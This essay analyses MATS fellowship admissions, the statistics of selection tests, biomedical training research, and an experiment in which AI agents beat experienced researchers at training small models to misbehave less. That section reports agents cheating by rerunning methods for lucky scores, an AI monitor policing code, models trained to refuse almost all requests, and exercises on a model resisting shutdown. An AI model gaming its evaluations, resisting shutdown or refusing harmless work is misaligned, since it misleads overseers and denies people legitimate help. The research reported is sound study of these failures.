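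The anonymous author appears to have had MATS's internal files. Two public MATS pages confirm the setting but not the findings, since neither mentions the analyses. *Summer 2026* gives the programme's size as 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and lists coding assessments and work tests among the possible admission steps. MATS's advice to applicants puts the share selected at 4 to 7%, which is consistent with 120 offers to 2,203 applicants (5.4%). The summaries in the analyses disagree with the tables in several places, so the tables are safer to rely on.

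### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

Until 2026, each mentor's stream mostly reviewed its own applicants. For the summer 2026 programme, MATS reviewed everyone centrally first. A language model screened out people who clearly fell short and then graded the rest against written rubrics. (MATS barred applicants from using a language model to write their answers.) For the empirical track, which 1,683 people chose, MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* gives the formula that combined the grades:

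composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills.

Machine learning engineering makes up half of technical execution, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. The formula multiplies the research score by 0.85 if the applicant's experience is adjacent to the streams they want, and by 0.60 if it is distant.

Suppose a hypothetical physicist applies with a research score of 3, which the discount for adjacent experience reduces to 2.55. She scores 2 for machine learning engineering, 4 for software and 3 for mathematics, which gives her a technical execution score of 2.8. With a 3 for soft skills, her composite is about 2.7 out of 4, above the average of 2.46 among empirical applicants who reached the final stage.

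About 600 people with the highest composite scores advanced to the final stage, where mentors reviewed and ranked applicants to their streams. MATS made about 120 offers and waitlisted another 63 people. The detailed tables list 791 empirical applicants at this stage, partly because MATS also advanced people by other routes, such as a top-10% score on the coding test.

### Predicting whom mentors choose

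The analyses use the AUC ("area under the curve") to measure how well a score predicts a yes-or-no outcome. When the outcome is whether any mentor ranked an applicant, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen ranked applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen unranked one, counting a tie as half. A useless score has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. If there are no ties, an AUC of 0.70 means the unranked applicant scored higher in three pairs out of ten.

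Across the whole empirical pool, the composite had an AUC of 0.82 for predicting whether at least one mentor would rank an applicant, but only 0.68 among applicants who reached the final stage. Much of the higher figure is circular, because MATS used the composite to decide which applicants mentors saw, and mentors couldn't rank the others. The applicants who got through also had more similar scores, which made them harder to distinguish using the composite.

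For summer 2026, some streams also tested applicants' research taste by asking them to evaluate an imaginary research direction in a scenario about nanobots. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.63 for predicting whether mentors ranked an applicant, based on the 393 people who took the test. Mentors ranked 47% of those whose answers exceeded expectations and 12% of those whose answers fell below them. The composite did about as well for the same people (0.62), but the two scores were almost uncorrelated (0.03). Using both raised the AUC to 0.67, though the gain was small enough to be due to chance.

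MATS flagged 24 of the 393 applicants for misusing AI tools. Their average score was 64.2, almost the same as the 64.4 of the best honest group, but mentors ranked only three of them. Judged by scores alone, most of them would have passed for the strongest candidates, which is a serious problem for any take-home test.

Mentors may have looked at the exercise results when they ranked people, so an AUC of 0.63 could partly reflect their trust in the exercise. It doesn't measure whether the people who did well went on to do better research, because the fellows hadn't started when the analysis was written. They finished in August 2026, so MATS should now have the ratings to check this.

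### The coding test

The three earlier programmes, which MATS numbers 7 to 9, do have ratings. All three used the same commercial coding test, made by CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* gives these results:

| Programme | Applicants with a coding score | Admitted | AUC for admission | Fellows with a score and a rating | Correlation with mentor rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
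| 7 | 499 | 60 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| 8 | 894 | 72 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| 9 | 924 | 117 | 0.78 | 71 | +0.02 |

Applicants with high coding scores were more likely to get into MATS, but mentors did not rate them more highly once they were in. The author considers this finding robust and recommends that MATS drop the coding test or give it less weight.

It isn't surprising that the test predicted admission, since it was part of the application and reviewers probably used the scores. The analysis also gave a score of zero to anyone caught cheating, so every cheater MATS rejected counts as a correct prediction. There are several reasons to doubt that the near-zero correlations with ratings mean MATS was selecting people for a skill that doesn't matter.

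### Small groups and similar scores

With about 70 fellows, chance alone makes a correlation uncertain by about 0.24 in either direction, so the result for programme 9 is compatible with anything from a weak negative relationship (−0.21) to a moderately useful positive one (+0.25).

Range restriction, the narrower spread of scores among admitted people, also makes a useful test harder to recognise. Suppose that a test correlates 0.40 with performance among everyone who applies, and that a programme admits the top 8%, the share of coding-test takers who got into programme 8. If the scores follow a bell curve, those of the people admitted are only about 0.40 times as spread out as before. Writing r for the original correlation and u for this ratio, the correlation among those admitted is

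r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²) = 0.16 / 0.93 = 0.17.

So a test that was quite informative about applicants would look nearly uninformative among fellows, and a group of 70 would usually be too small to distinguish a correlation of 0.17 from zero.

Neither problem fully explains the results. Assuming the true correlation was the same in all three programmes, combining them gives an estimate of −0.09, with a range from −0.23 to +0.05 that excludes 0.17. MATS also didn't select on coding alone. An AUC of 0.70 means that many rejected applicants outscored admitted ones, so the fellows' scores were probably more varied than in the example, and a correlation of 0.40 among applicants should have shrunk less. Either the coding test's correlation among applicants was below 0.40, or something else lowered the correlation measured among fellows.

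### Admission by either route

Admitting people for different strengths can completely hide a real effect. Suppose 400 people apply, 100 of each kind in the table below, which shows the ratings they would get as fellows. Strong coding adds one point to anyone's rating, and a research record adds two.

| | No research record | Research record |
|---|---|---|
| Weak coding | 5 | 7 |
| Strong coding | 6 | 8 |

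The programme admits anyone with at least one strength and rejects the 100 people with neither. Half of the strong coders it admits are rated 6 and half are rated 8, so they average 7. The weak coders it admits all have a research record, and they also average 7. An analyst who saw only the fellows would conclude that coding made no difference, although being a strong coder raises anyone's rating by one point. If few applicants had both strengths, strong coders would look worse than weak ones.

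MATS seems to choose people in roughly this way. MATS's *Does signal-agreement predict ranking better than any single signal?* reports that in the final stage for summer 2026, mentors ranked 16.5% of applicants who had an above-average composite but little else in their favour. They ranked 18.2% of those with a below-average composite who did well on at least two other measures, such as the coding test or the research-taste exercise. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that 14 people who had missed the ordinary cut-off also entered the final stage because of outstanding coding scores, and that mentors ranked five of them.

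In programmes 7 to 9, coding scores had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings for research execution (−0.09, −0.08 and −0.04). They correlated negatively with ratings for "mission alignment", presumably a fellow's commitment to making AI safe (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). These last three correlations average about −0.25, which is unlikely to be chance. Admission by either route would produce this pattern, because someone who got in with a mediocre coding score probably had other strengths. But the pattern would also fit the complaint of the critic who argued with Ryan Kidd, that a prestigious fellowship attracts skilled programmers who care little about the risks. MATS could separate these explanations by checking whether coding skill and commitment go together among all applicants, including those it rejected.

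The results are a good reason to stop using small differences in coding scores to choose between strong applicants. They are much weaker evidence for dropping the test, because hardly anyone who failed it badly became a fellow.

### All the features together

R-squared measures how much of the variation in an outcome a set of predictors accounts for together, and it equals the squared correlation when there is only one predictor. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines coding scores, education, listed skills and, for programmes 8 and 9, reviewer scores. Its formulas accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentor ratings in the three programmes.

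The author summarises this as "at most ~25%", but two of the three figures are higher. The author may have carried this limit over from an earlier summary of programme 8, which gave the same one.

The R-squared figures are too high because a formula fitted to 55 people picks up coincidences. Each irrelevant feature added raises R-squared by about 0.02 on average. The analysis seems to have used five features for programme 7 and nine for the other two. If so, the standard adjustment reduces 8%, 34% and 26% to about zero, 23% and 12%. A limit of 25% may therefore be about right, though not for the reason the author gives.

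Human judgement did better than automated sorting in these data. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* compares four scores from reviewers with counts from a language model that sorted each applicant's skills into "familiar", "applied" and "expert". The reviewers' scores accounted for 16 to 18% of the variation in ratings. The counts accounted for 5 to 6%, little more than three irrelevant features would account for. The author points out that this comparison is unfair to the summer 2026 process, in which the language model also graded applicants on a much fuller rubric. Still, MATS used that rubric to decide which applicants reached the mentors before anyone had compared its grades with fellows' performance.

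Publications are a more objective outcome than ratings. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that application features predicted which fellows would publish at least one paper after the programme, with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.78. In programmes 8 and 9, the reviewers' score for earlier publications contributed most. But the author tested the formulas on the same fellows used to fit them, and one group had only 21 people, so its true AUC could be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.97. Fellows from programme 9 had had only about six months to publish, so the formula for them may mostly identify people who publish quickly.

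### What mentor ratings measure

Mentors score each fellow on skill in their field, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* reports that a single factor accounts for 60 to 69% of the variation in these four scores, which implies an average correlation of about 0.5 between pairs of scores. If the scores were unrelated, no single factor could account for much more than a quarter of the variation.

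The author attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor's general impression of someone affects every score they give. That is plausible, since there is no obvious reason why a better programmer would also care more about safety. But some of the overlap could be real. A fellow who works hard will probably learn more about the field and also run better experiments. A second person's scores would help tell the two explanations apart, because two people are less likely to share a general impression than one person is to let the same impression affect all four scores.

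A second rater would also show how much a rating depends on who gives it. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) combines 132 samples from ordinary workplaces and finds that two supervisors' ratings of the same person correlate at about 0.65. If mentors are about as consistent, a test that correlates 0.40 with applicants' true performance would correlate only 0.32 with mentors' ratings. If MATS admitted only the top 8% of scorers, the correlation among those admitted would fall to 0.13. MATS would need about 460 rated fellows to have an 80% chance of detecting it, nearly three-quarters of everyone who has ever taken part.

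MATS's closest thing to a second opinion on fellows is reviewers' grading of the research plans they write during the programme. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares those grades with mentors' ratings and reports correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in programmes 7 to 9. The grades were no better at predicting whether fellows later published. Some disagreement is reasonable, because a fellow's plan and work can differ in quality. But MATS uses blind reviews of fellows' work to help decide who gets an extension, and correlations this low suggest that a fellow's chances could depend a lot on whose opinion counts for more.

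Kidd based his claim that fellows' technical ability has risen consistently partly on mentor ratings. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives average ratings of 7.2, 7.3, 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 for programmes 6 to 9, so they barely rose. Kidd may also have had earlier programmes in mind. In any case, mentors probably compare fellows with others they have supervised recently, so the average could stay the same even if fellows improved.

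MATS also made a comparison that doesn't rely on mentors' opinions. Applicants to a large stream run with Anthropic and OpenAI took a five-hour research engineering test that MATS hadn't designed. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports that the scores of the 87 who completed it had correlations of 0.05 with the composite and 0.15 with the coding test. Neither correlation is distinguishable from zero, but all 87 had already passed several rounds of selection, so range restriction applies here too.

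### How ordinary hiring tests compare

Psychologists have studied hiring tests for decades, with far more data than MATS has. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues restate their 2022 review's estimates of how strongly common hiring methods correlate with overall job performance.

| Method | Earlier estimate (1998) | 2022 review |
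|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers against a fixed scale. Structured interviews predict performance best on average, but their correlation with performance varies widely, from 0.18 to 0.66 in the middle 80% of settings.

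Most of the estimates fell because earlier reviewers had corrected too much for range restriction. Range restriction makes tests look worse than they are, so the reviewers adjusted the correlations upwards. They took the size of the adjustment from studies that tested applicants and followed those hired, then applied it to all the studies. But about 80% of the studies had tested existing employees, whom the employer had chosen by other means and whose scores usually varied almost as much as those of applicants, so the adjustment made the tests look too good. Critics replied that range restriction can also matter among existing employees. Sackett and colleagues agree that it can, but only if the employer was very selective and had used a method closely related to the test.

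An adjustment makes sense for MATS's data because applicants took the coding test before MATS chose among them. The adjustment should use the real spread of scores rather than a guess. MATS could calculate the standard deviation of coding scores among applicants and among fellows in a few minutes, and publishing both would let readers replace the 0.40 in the example above with the actual ratio.

The review also suggests that MATS's admissions process is no worse than most. Even a correlation of 0.42 accounts for only 18% of the variation in performance. A combination of six methods reaches about 0.61, or 37%, but that figure is corrected for inconsistent ratings and MATS's figures aren't. Employers in general can't predict most of the variation in performance, and research is probably harder to predict than the average job.

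### Doctoral students and the GRE

Biomedical doctoral programmes have faced the same question about the GRE, a standardised test of verbal reasoning, mathematics and writing for graduate school applicants. *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications* (Hall, O'Connell and Cook, 2017) followed 280 students at the University of North Carolina. None of GRE scores, university grades, months of research experience or interview ratings distinguished students who published several first-author papers from those who published none.

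Referees' ratings predicted research performance better. Referees rated applicants from 1 (exceptional) to 5 (below average). Students who went on to publish at least three first-author papers had an average rating of 1.60, compared with 1.93 for those who appeared only as a middle author. Students who published nothing also had worse ratings than the first group, but that difference could have been due to chance.

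Moneta-Koehler, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School*, found much the same in the records of 683 students at Vanderbilt University. GRE scores didn't predict who would finish the doctorate, publish more papers or win a grant. They moderately predicted first-semester grades, which come from work more like a test.

Both studies included only admitted students, so they have the same weaknesses as MATS's analysis. Vanderbilt said that applicants with low GRE scores had to excel in at least one other part of the application, which resembles MATS's admission by either route. The success of the low scorers it admitted therefore doesn't show that a typical low scorer would have done as well.

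Another Vanderbilt programme largely avoided this problem. Its admissions committee received GRE scores but ignored them, and chose students by their letters, personal statements and interviews. The students' scores ranged from the 1st to the 91st percentile. *The GRE over the entire range of scores lacks predictive ability* (Sealy, Saunders and colleagues, 2019) found no clear relationship between these scores and the number of papers the students published.

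This is a much better design, but only 28 students had completed the doctorate. Sealy and colleagues say the data have "sufficient precision to rule out even mild relationships". Their own figures don't support this. They estimate that a student 20 percentile points higher in mathematics published 15% more papers, but the range runs from 5% fewer to 39% more, and a 39% difference would be large enough to matter. Other studies also disagree about the GRE. *Performance measures of racially underrepresented Ph.D. students in biomedical sciences* cites a study of 1,753 students in which GRE scores and university grades were useful predictors of publications.

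### What MATS could test next

MATS has kept both kinds of test. For the winter 2027 programme, it gave empirical applicants one or two assessments of research taste and technical implementation, and the coding assessment took three to five hours. Applicants also took a new 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning.

The reasoning test resembles a cognitive ability test. Such tests predict performance in most jobs fairly weakly, with an average correlation of 0.23 in studies from this century. But Sackett and colleagues note that they have long been among the best predictors of how well people learn, and a fellowship is partly training. The test is also quick, so it may be worth using as a first screen. MATS could learn more by copying Vanderbilt and hiding the reasoning scores from everyone involved in admissions for a programme or two. It could then compare the scores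 with the later work of fellows who were chosen without them.

References may be the most promising thing to study. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* finds that programme 9 fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation got slightly higher ratings than the others (7.7 against 7.3), but this information didn't improve on predictions from the reviewers' scores. The analysis covers only where the referees worked, whereas in North Carolina the useful information was how highly referees rated the applicant. MATS already sends referees a form with its own questions, so it may only need to compare their answers with how the fellows turned out.

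## A test of experienced researchers against AI agents

Fellowships and their admission tests reward people who can run experiments well, and AI agents now do a good deal of that work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents and 28 experienced researchers to find ways of training small models to misbehave less. Chen did the work as an Anthropic fellow. The agents' best methods beat the best human ideas on every failure the researchers tried to fix, but only the agents could test and revise their ideas.

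### The agents' task

Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one alignment failure at a time. Four other agents first read the literature and wrote a shared survey. The five then repeated these steps for up to 48 hours, or until their scores stopped improving:

1. Read the survey and the results so far, search the web, and choose a training method.
2. Write a short paper explaining the method, before seeing any results.
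3. Submit the code to an AI monitor, which rejects methods that use benchmark data or copy a stronger model's behaviour.
4. Train the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, the type of chip used for AI training.
5. Send the trained model to a separate evaluator, then post the score and the code where the other agents can see them.

The agents knew which benchmarks counted but never saw the test questions. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed:

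closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A model that improves from 0.60 to 0.90 has closed 75% of the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so uneven results lower it. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps scores 40%, although the ordinary average is 57%. If it closed none of the third gap, it would score zero. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

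| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed by the best method | Methods proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for what the user wants | 96% | 44 |
| Deception | Says what it knows is false, under pressure | 82% | 163 |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document | 79% | 151 |
| Jailbreaks | Gives in to a disguised harmful request | 67% | 152 |
| Social bias | Writes differently about different groups | 60% | 170 |
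| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information | 57% | 209 |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 162 |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% | 200 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | 188 |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 221 |

For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents didn't know about, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. A second monitor judged that 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) involved cheating, mostly by rerunning the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 was the method reported for any failure.

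### What the researchers were allowed to do

The 28 researchers had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea to describe a training method in a web form. They could use AI to find papers and write up the idea, but the concept had to be their own. Chen and colleagues implemented the 30 ideas, which covered seven of the failures, and trained a model three times with each one. The researchers could not revise an idea after seeing its score.

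The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. A method scores zero if it fails to improve even one benchmark, which is hard to foresee without running the method.

The publicised figures for deception exaggerate the difference between the agents and the researchers. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%, but the 85% averages the best methods from several runs, while the 20% averages all six human ideas. Anthropic also says the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which would mean that the best human idea closed roughly 60 to 70% of the gap and the other five averaged about 11%. So one of the six researchers had a very good idea, but nobody could be sure which one without testing them all.

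The two sides also had very different resources. Five agents working for 6.4 hours put in a total of 32 hours, four times the limit for one human idea. At the average pace of a 48-hour run with 150 methods, they would have tried about 20 by then. The final comparison was between the best of roughly 150 tested methods and the best of about four untested ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the highest of many noisy scores makes the agents look better than they are.

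The agents were much cheaper, though. Each cost about $4 an hour, so a full 48-hour search by five of them cost $960, not counting the GPUs. The researchers earned $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 for one idea.

The experiment is good evidence that automated search can cheaply beat an expert's first proposal when a failure already has benchmarks and each attempt takes half an hour. It doesn't show that experts would lose if they could run experiments too. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an earlier test on using weak models to supervise stronger ones. People had a better chance in that test because two of the company's researchers spent seven days refining their methods. A fair comparison would give the 28 researchers the same two days, the same evaluator and agents to write their code.

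### Starting from human ideas

Chen and colleagues also ran 30 new searches that each started from one of the human ideas. The agents had to implement the idea faithfully and give it a fair try before they could abandon it. These searches did about as well as 30 others in which the agents chose their own direction.

For jailbreaks, they also tried giving each of the five agents a different human idea. This made the search more varied at first, with a spread of methods equivalent to using 3.7 types equally, compared with 2.8 when all five agents started from the same idea. The extra variety was gone within about 20 methods, and later in the search all the teams were down to the equivalent of 1.3 types. Agents that can see one another's scores and code have an obvious reason to copy whichever is scoring best.

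Human ideas may still be useful to the agents. All of them had read a survey of human research, so the experiment shows only that one more human idea added little to what they had already read. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method were nearly the same. Both trained the model to answer under pressure as it would answer a plain question. The experiment also didn't include a researcher who checks the results every few hours and tells the agents what to try next, which is closer to what a mentor does.

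### Which skills become less scarce

Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, separates conceptual research, empirical research and direct work. Conceptual research means working out what to aim for and how to measure it, empirical research means designing and running experiments once the aim is set, and direct work means making a particular AI system more aligned. He counts benchmark design as conceptual, although in practice it is closely tied to experiments and often the hardest part of them. He expected agents to be able to find training methods that raise scores on an alignment benchmark "in the not-too-distant future", but Chen and colleagues had shown this for ten failures three months earlier.

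| Part of the work | Who did it in the experiment |
|---|---|
| Choosing the ten failures | People |
| Choosing and checking the benchmarks | People, who read about 25 questions and 25 model answers for each |
| Proposing training methods | Agents and, separately, the 28 researchers |
| Running and tuning experiments over many attempts | Agents |
| Checking the code for broken rules | An AI monitor |
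| Deciding what the results mean | People |

The ability to run and tune experiments and propose variations on published methods has therefore become much less scarce, at least for problems like these. The experiment didn't test whether agents can choose the problems, design the measures or judge what the results mean.

The choice of measures strongly affected the results. When Chen and colleagues scored a team of agents on a single prompt-injection benchmark, the agents' method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed 2% of the gap on a second benchmark and widened the gap on a third by 12%. Agents scored on a single jailbreak benchmark found methods that made the model refuse almost everything, and one of the resulting models answered only 6% of harmless requests. Chen and colleagues had anticipated this and added a check that rejected such models.

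Chen and colleagues say that the best methods largely preserve general capability, though they note that their check rules out only a collapse. They report that instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, and the check could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. But if the training had no effect and the ten results were independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times. Some of the results share a model, so they aren't fully independent, but the training probably did make the models somewhat worse at following instructions. A newcomer needs to know some statistics to see why ten small drops are stronger evidence than one.

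Checking agents' work becomes harder as they produce more of it. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases at Arcadia Impact, where a single run produced a couple of hundred sets of proposed code changes, written in dense jargon. Researchers who read them often formed wrong impressions.

Much alignment research also has no benchmark to settle disagreements. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that agents could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments without intending to deceive. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* is more optimistic about experimental work, because people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science, but predicts that conceptual research will be harder to evaluate.

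David Demitri Africa concludes that, as execution gets easier, the field should stop funding "implementation capacity" and invest heavily in researchers with good taste. The first recommendation seems too strong, since many of today's researchers with good taste started by implementing other people's ideas.

### Learning judgement from routine work

Osmani (2026), in *Earning taste and judgment*, attributes almost all of his taste in software to writing boilerplate code and fixing bugs thousands of times. Agents now do that work, so he thinks junior developers have to acquire judgement deliberately. If the same is true of research, good judgement will become harder to acquire just as it becomes more valuable. His evidence is his own career, though, and it is hard to know which parts of a long apprenticeship were necessary.

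Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher at Anthropic, is less worried about coding. In a June 2026 talk, published in Chinese as Huxiu's *Anthropic科学家：如果AGI三年内到来，读博士还有意义吗？* (2026), he said that he now rarely reads code, let alone writes it, and compared the change to the move from punch cards to Python. He thinks students must still understand what their code does and question the charts a model gives them, and that they should write their own first drafts because writing is how they find out what they think. But he learned to question charts before agents could make them, so his success with agents doesn't show that a beginner can skip learning to work without them.

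Agents could also give trainees more practice at judging experiments. In a version of Nanda's exercise of predicting a paper's results, a trainee could write down which of the next ten methods in an automated search will work and why, then check the scores that evening. In a week, they could see more ideas succeed or fail than most fellows test in three months. But they would be practising only on problems that have a score, and would still need a mentor to tell them whether the score was worth improving.

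### Experiments on learning with AI help

Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested a narrower version of Osmani's worry in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They randomly assigned software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Anthropic's summary describes 52 mostly junior engineers who had used Python at least weekly for over a year. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. The assistant could see their code and would write the correct answer if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

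The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group that coded by hand averaged 67%. The difference is 0.74 standard deviations, which puts the average hand-coder ahead of about 77% of the AI group. The gap was largest on debugging questions. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered as much as whether they had one. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

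| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix the bugs | 4 | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than those who coded by hand. The difference doesn't prove that asking for explanations protects learning, because people chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked good questions may already have been better programmers.

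Other experiments found different average effects. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several of them. In trials with 1,222 people, AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. Fan and colleagues gave 117 people ChatGPT or other support for an essay. ChatGPT improved the essays but made no detectable difference to what people learned. Contractor and Reyes found that AI help raised unaided test scores among 211 people by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains went mainly to people who had asked for explanations, while those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains once they could no longer use it.

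In several of these experiments, people who asked the AI for explanations learned more, but in each case they had chosen how to use it. A course could test whether asking for explanations improves learning by assigning the method at random. For example, on the day ARENA's participants build GPT-2, half of the pairs could be limited to asking AI for explanations while the other half used it without restrictions. A week later, all of them could look for bugs in a different transformer, alone and without AI.

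Until someone does this, the safest approach is for learners to write and debug by hand the part an exercise is meant to teach, and let AI do the rest. In the GPT-2 exercise, that means writing the attention head themselves and leaving the plotting code to an assistant. This judgement is based on short experiments. Shen and Tamkin tested people minutes after they finished, so their results don't show whether the gap would remain after months of practice. But debugging is the worst skill to lose, because people who supervise agents spend much of their time looking for mistakes in code they didn't write.

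### What programmes have changed

ARENA used to tell learners to do its exercises without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, because details such as the exact multiplications in an attention head help people understand how a model works. When ARENA announced its new material in early 2026, its founder said he now generally leaned towards recommending that more people use language models to get through it faster, completing only the exercises that seem worthwhile. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest this is risky, because a beginner may not know which exercises are worth doing by hand.

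In the new exercises, learners also find out why experiments fail. In one, they work out what went wrong inside a model when an attempt to steer it by changing its activations failed. In another set, they test whether a model resisted being shut down because it was misaligned or for a more innocent reason. Learners thus practise the checking that Chen and colleagues left to people. Measurement remains a weak point. After the summer course, ARENA reported that some participants wanted clearer guidance on what makes one evaluation better than another, including how to choose baselines and judge statistical significance.

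*A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, by a research manager at MATS, argues for a bigger change, because exercises with one correct answer and ready-made tests leave out the decisions that make research difficult. It would replace them with four one-week research projects, after an introductory week on coding with language models, estimating computing needs and managing projects. Applicants would already have to know ARENA's current material. An ARENA organiser replied that the projects probably would teach more to people who had worked through that material, but that people generally struggle to work through it alone. Several commenters preferred the projects as a next step after ARENA. That seems right, because people who have never built a transformer would probably have an agent do most of a one-week project.

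In the spring, Brown University (2026) ran a course on working with coding agents. According to its early findings, most students set their own limits on when to use agents. A majority worried that they didn't understand their own code, and most feared that using agents in introductory courses would reduce learning. Students found reviewing one another's work valuable, and several wanted more time on advanced skills such as coordinating agents.

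Admission tests treat AI differently depending on what they are meant to measure. MATS counts misuse of AI in its research-taste exercise as cheating. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open*, Nanda instead advised applicants to his 2025 stream on using language models for research. The applicants then spent 12 to 20 hours on an interpretability problem of their choice and explained what they had learned. A task like this is closer to the job, but an assessor needs to find out which decisions the applicant made. Asking the applicant in an interview to defend one choice and criticise one result would help.

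## How training affected the careers of biomedical scientists

No alignment programme seems to have published a comparison of its fellows with similar applicants it rejected. Biomedicine has better evidence, largely because the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, kept records of rejected applicants.

### Doctors who wanted to avoid Vietnam

During the Vietnam War, a newly qualified American doctor could meet his military obligation by spending two or three years doing research at the NIH's campus in Maryland. Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness (2019), in *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research*, asked whether this training changed the doctors' careers. Trainees worked under an NIH scientist and could take evening courses in basic science. Because of the draft, many people applied who had no particular plans to do research. By rough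 estimates, 20% of eligible graduates applied in 1963 and close to 80% in 1971.

The NIH screened applications on paper and interviewed the applicants who passed. Azoulay and colleagues compared 1,929 men who attended with 1,146 who reached the interview but didn't get a place, all of whom had applied between 1965 and 1975. Both groups had wanted a place and passed the same first screen.

Even so, attendees had published more papers than other applicants when they applied (an average of 1.0 versus 0.6), and more of them had doctorates. To correct for this, Azoulay and colleagues estimated each applicant's chance of admission from his record and gave more weight to those whose admission result was unexpected.

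Suppose 80 of 100 published applicants get in, and 40 of 100 unpublished applicants do. Two-thirds of the attendees have published, but only a quarter of the rejected applicants have. Weighting corrects for this by counting each person as 1 divided by the probability of their outcome, admission or rejection, given whether they had published. A published applicant who was rejected counts as 1 / 0.2 = 5 people, and an unpublished attendee counts as 1 / 0.4 = 2.5. After weighting, the attendees and the rejected applicants each represent 100 published and 100 unpublished applicants, so the comparison is fair with respect to publications.

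| Outcome | Rejected after interview | Attended | Difference after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job mainly research | 46% | 69% | 17 points |
| Last job mainly research | 30% | 52% | 19 points |
| Papers after training | 37 | 78 | 64% more |
| Citations to those papers | 1,988 | 5,131 | 78% more |
| Joined the research elite | 2.2% | 7.7% | 2.5 points |

The research elite here are people who won a Nobel Prize, joined one of the national academies or received one of two prestigious research awards. Seven attendees won Nobel Prizes and none of the rejected applicants did.

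The paper's abstract says that attendees were twice as likely to take a research job, but only the odds doubled. A rise from 50% to 67% doubles the odds from 1:1 to 2:1 but raises the probability by only about a third. An extra 17 people in every 100 going into research is still a large effect for a programme lasting two or three years.

The main weakness is that the interviewers may have noticed talent or determination that the index cards don't record. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that the interviewers noticed much. Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize, thought he got his place largely because he had studied literature and his interviewer's wife was a poet. Azoulay and colleagues also cite a medical school in Houston that admitted 50 students it had rejected after interview, because the state legislature ordered it to take more. Those students did about as well as the rest. Unstructured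 interviews also predict performance poorly in ordinary hiring.

They also calculated that, to explain the result for publications, unmeasured differences would have to be about 1.7 times as closely related to admission as all the measured ones together. Selection is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result. It could still explain some of the remaining 64%, since adjusting for measures as crude as the number of student papers had already reduced the estimate from 92%.

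### Applicants just above and below the line

Regression discontinuity compares applicants who scored just above a funding cut-off with those who scored just below it. If a difference of a point or two is mostly luck, as the method requires, the comparison depends less on knowing everything about the applicants.

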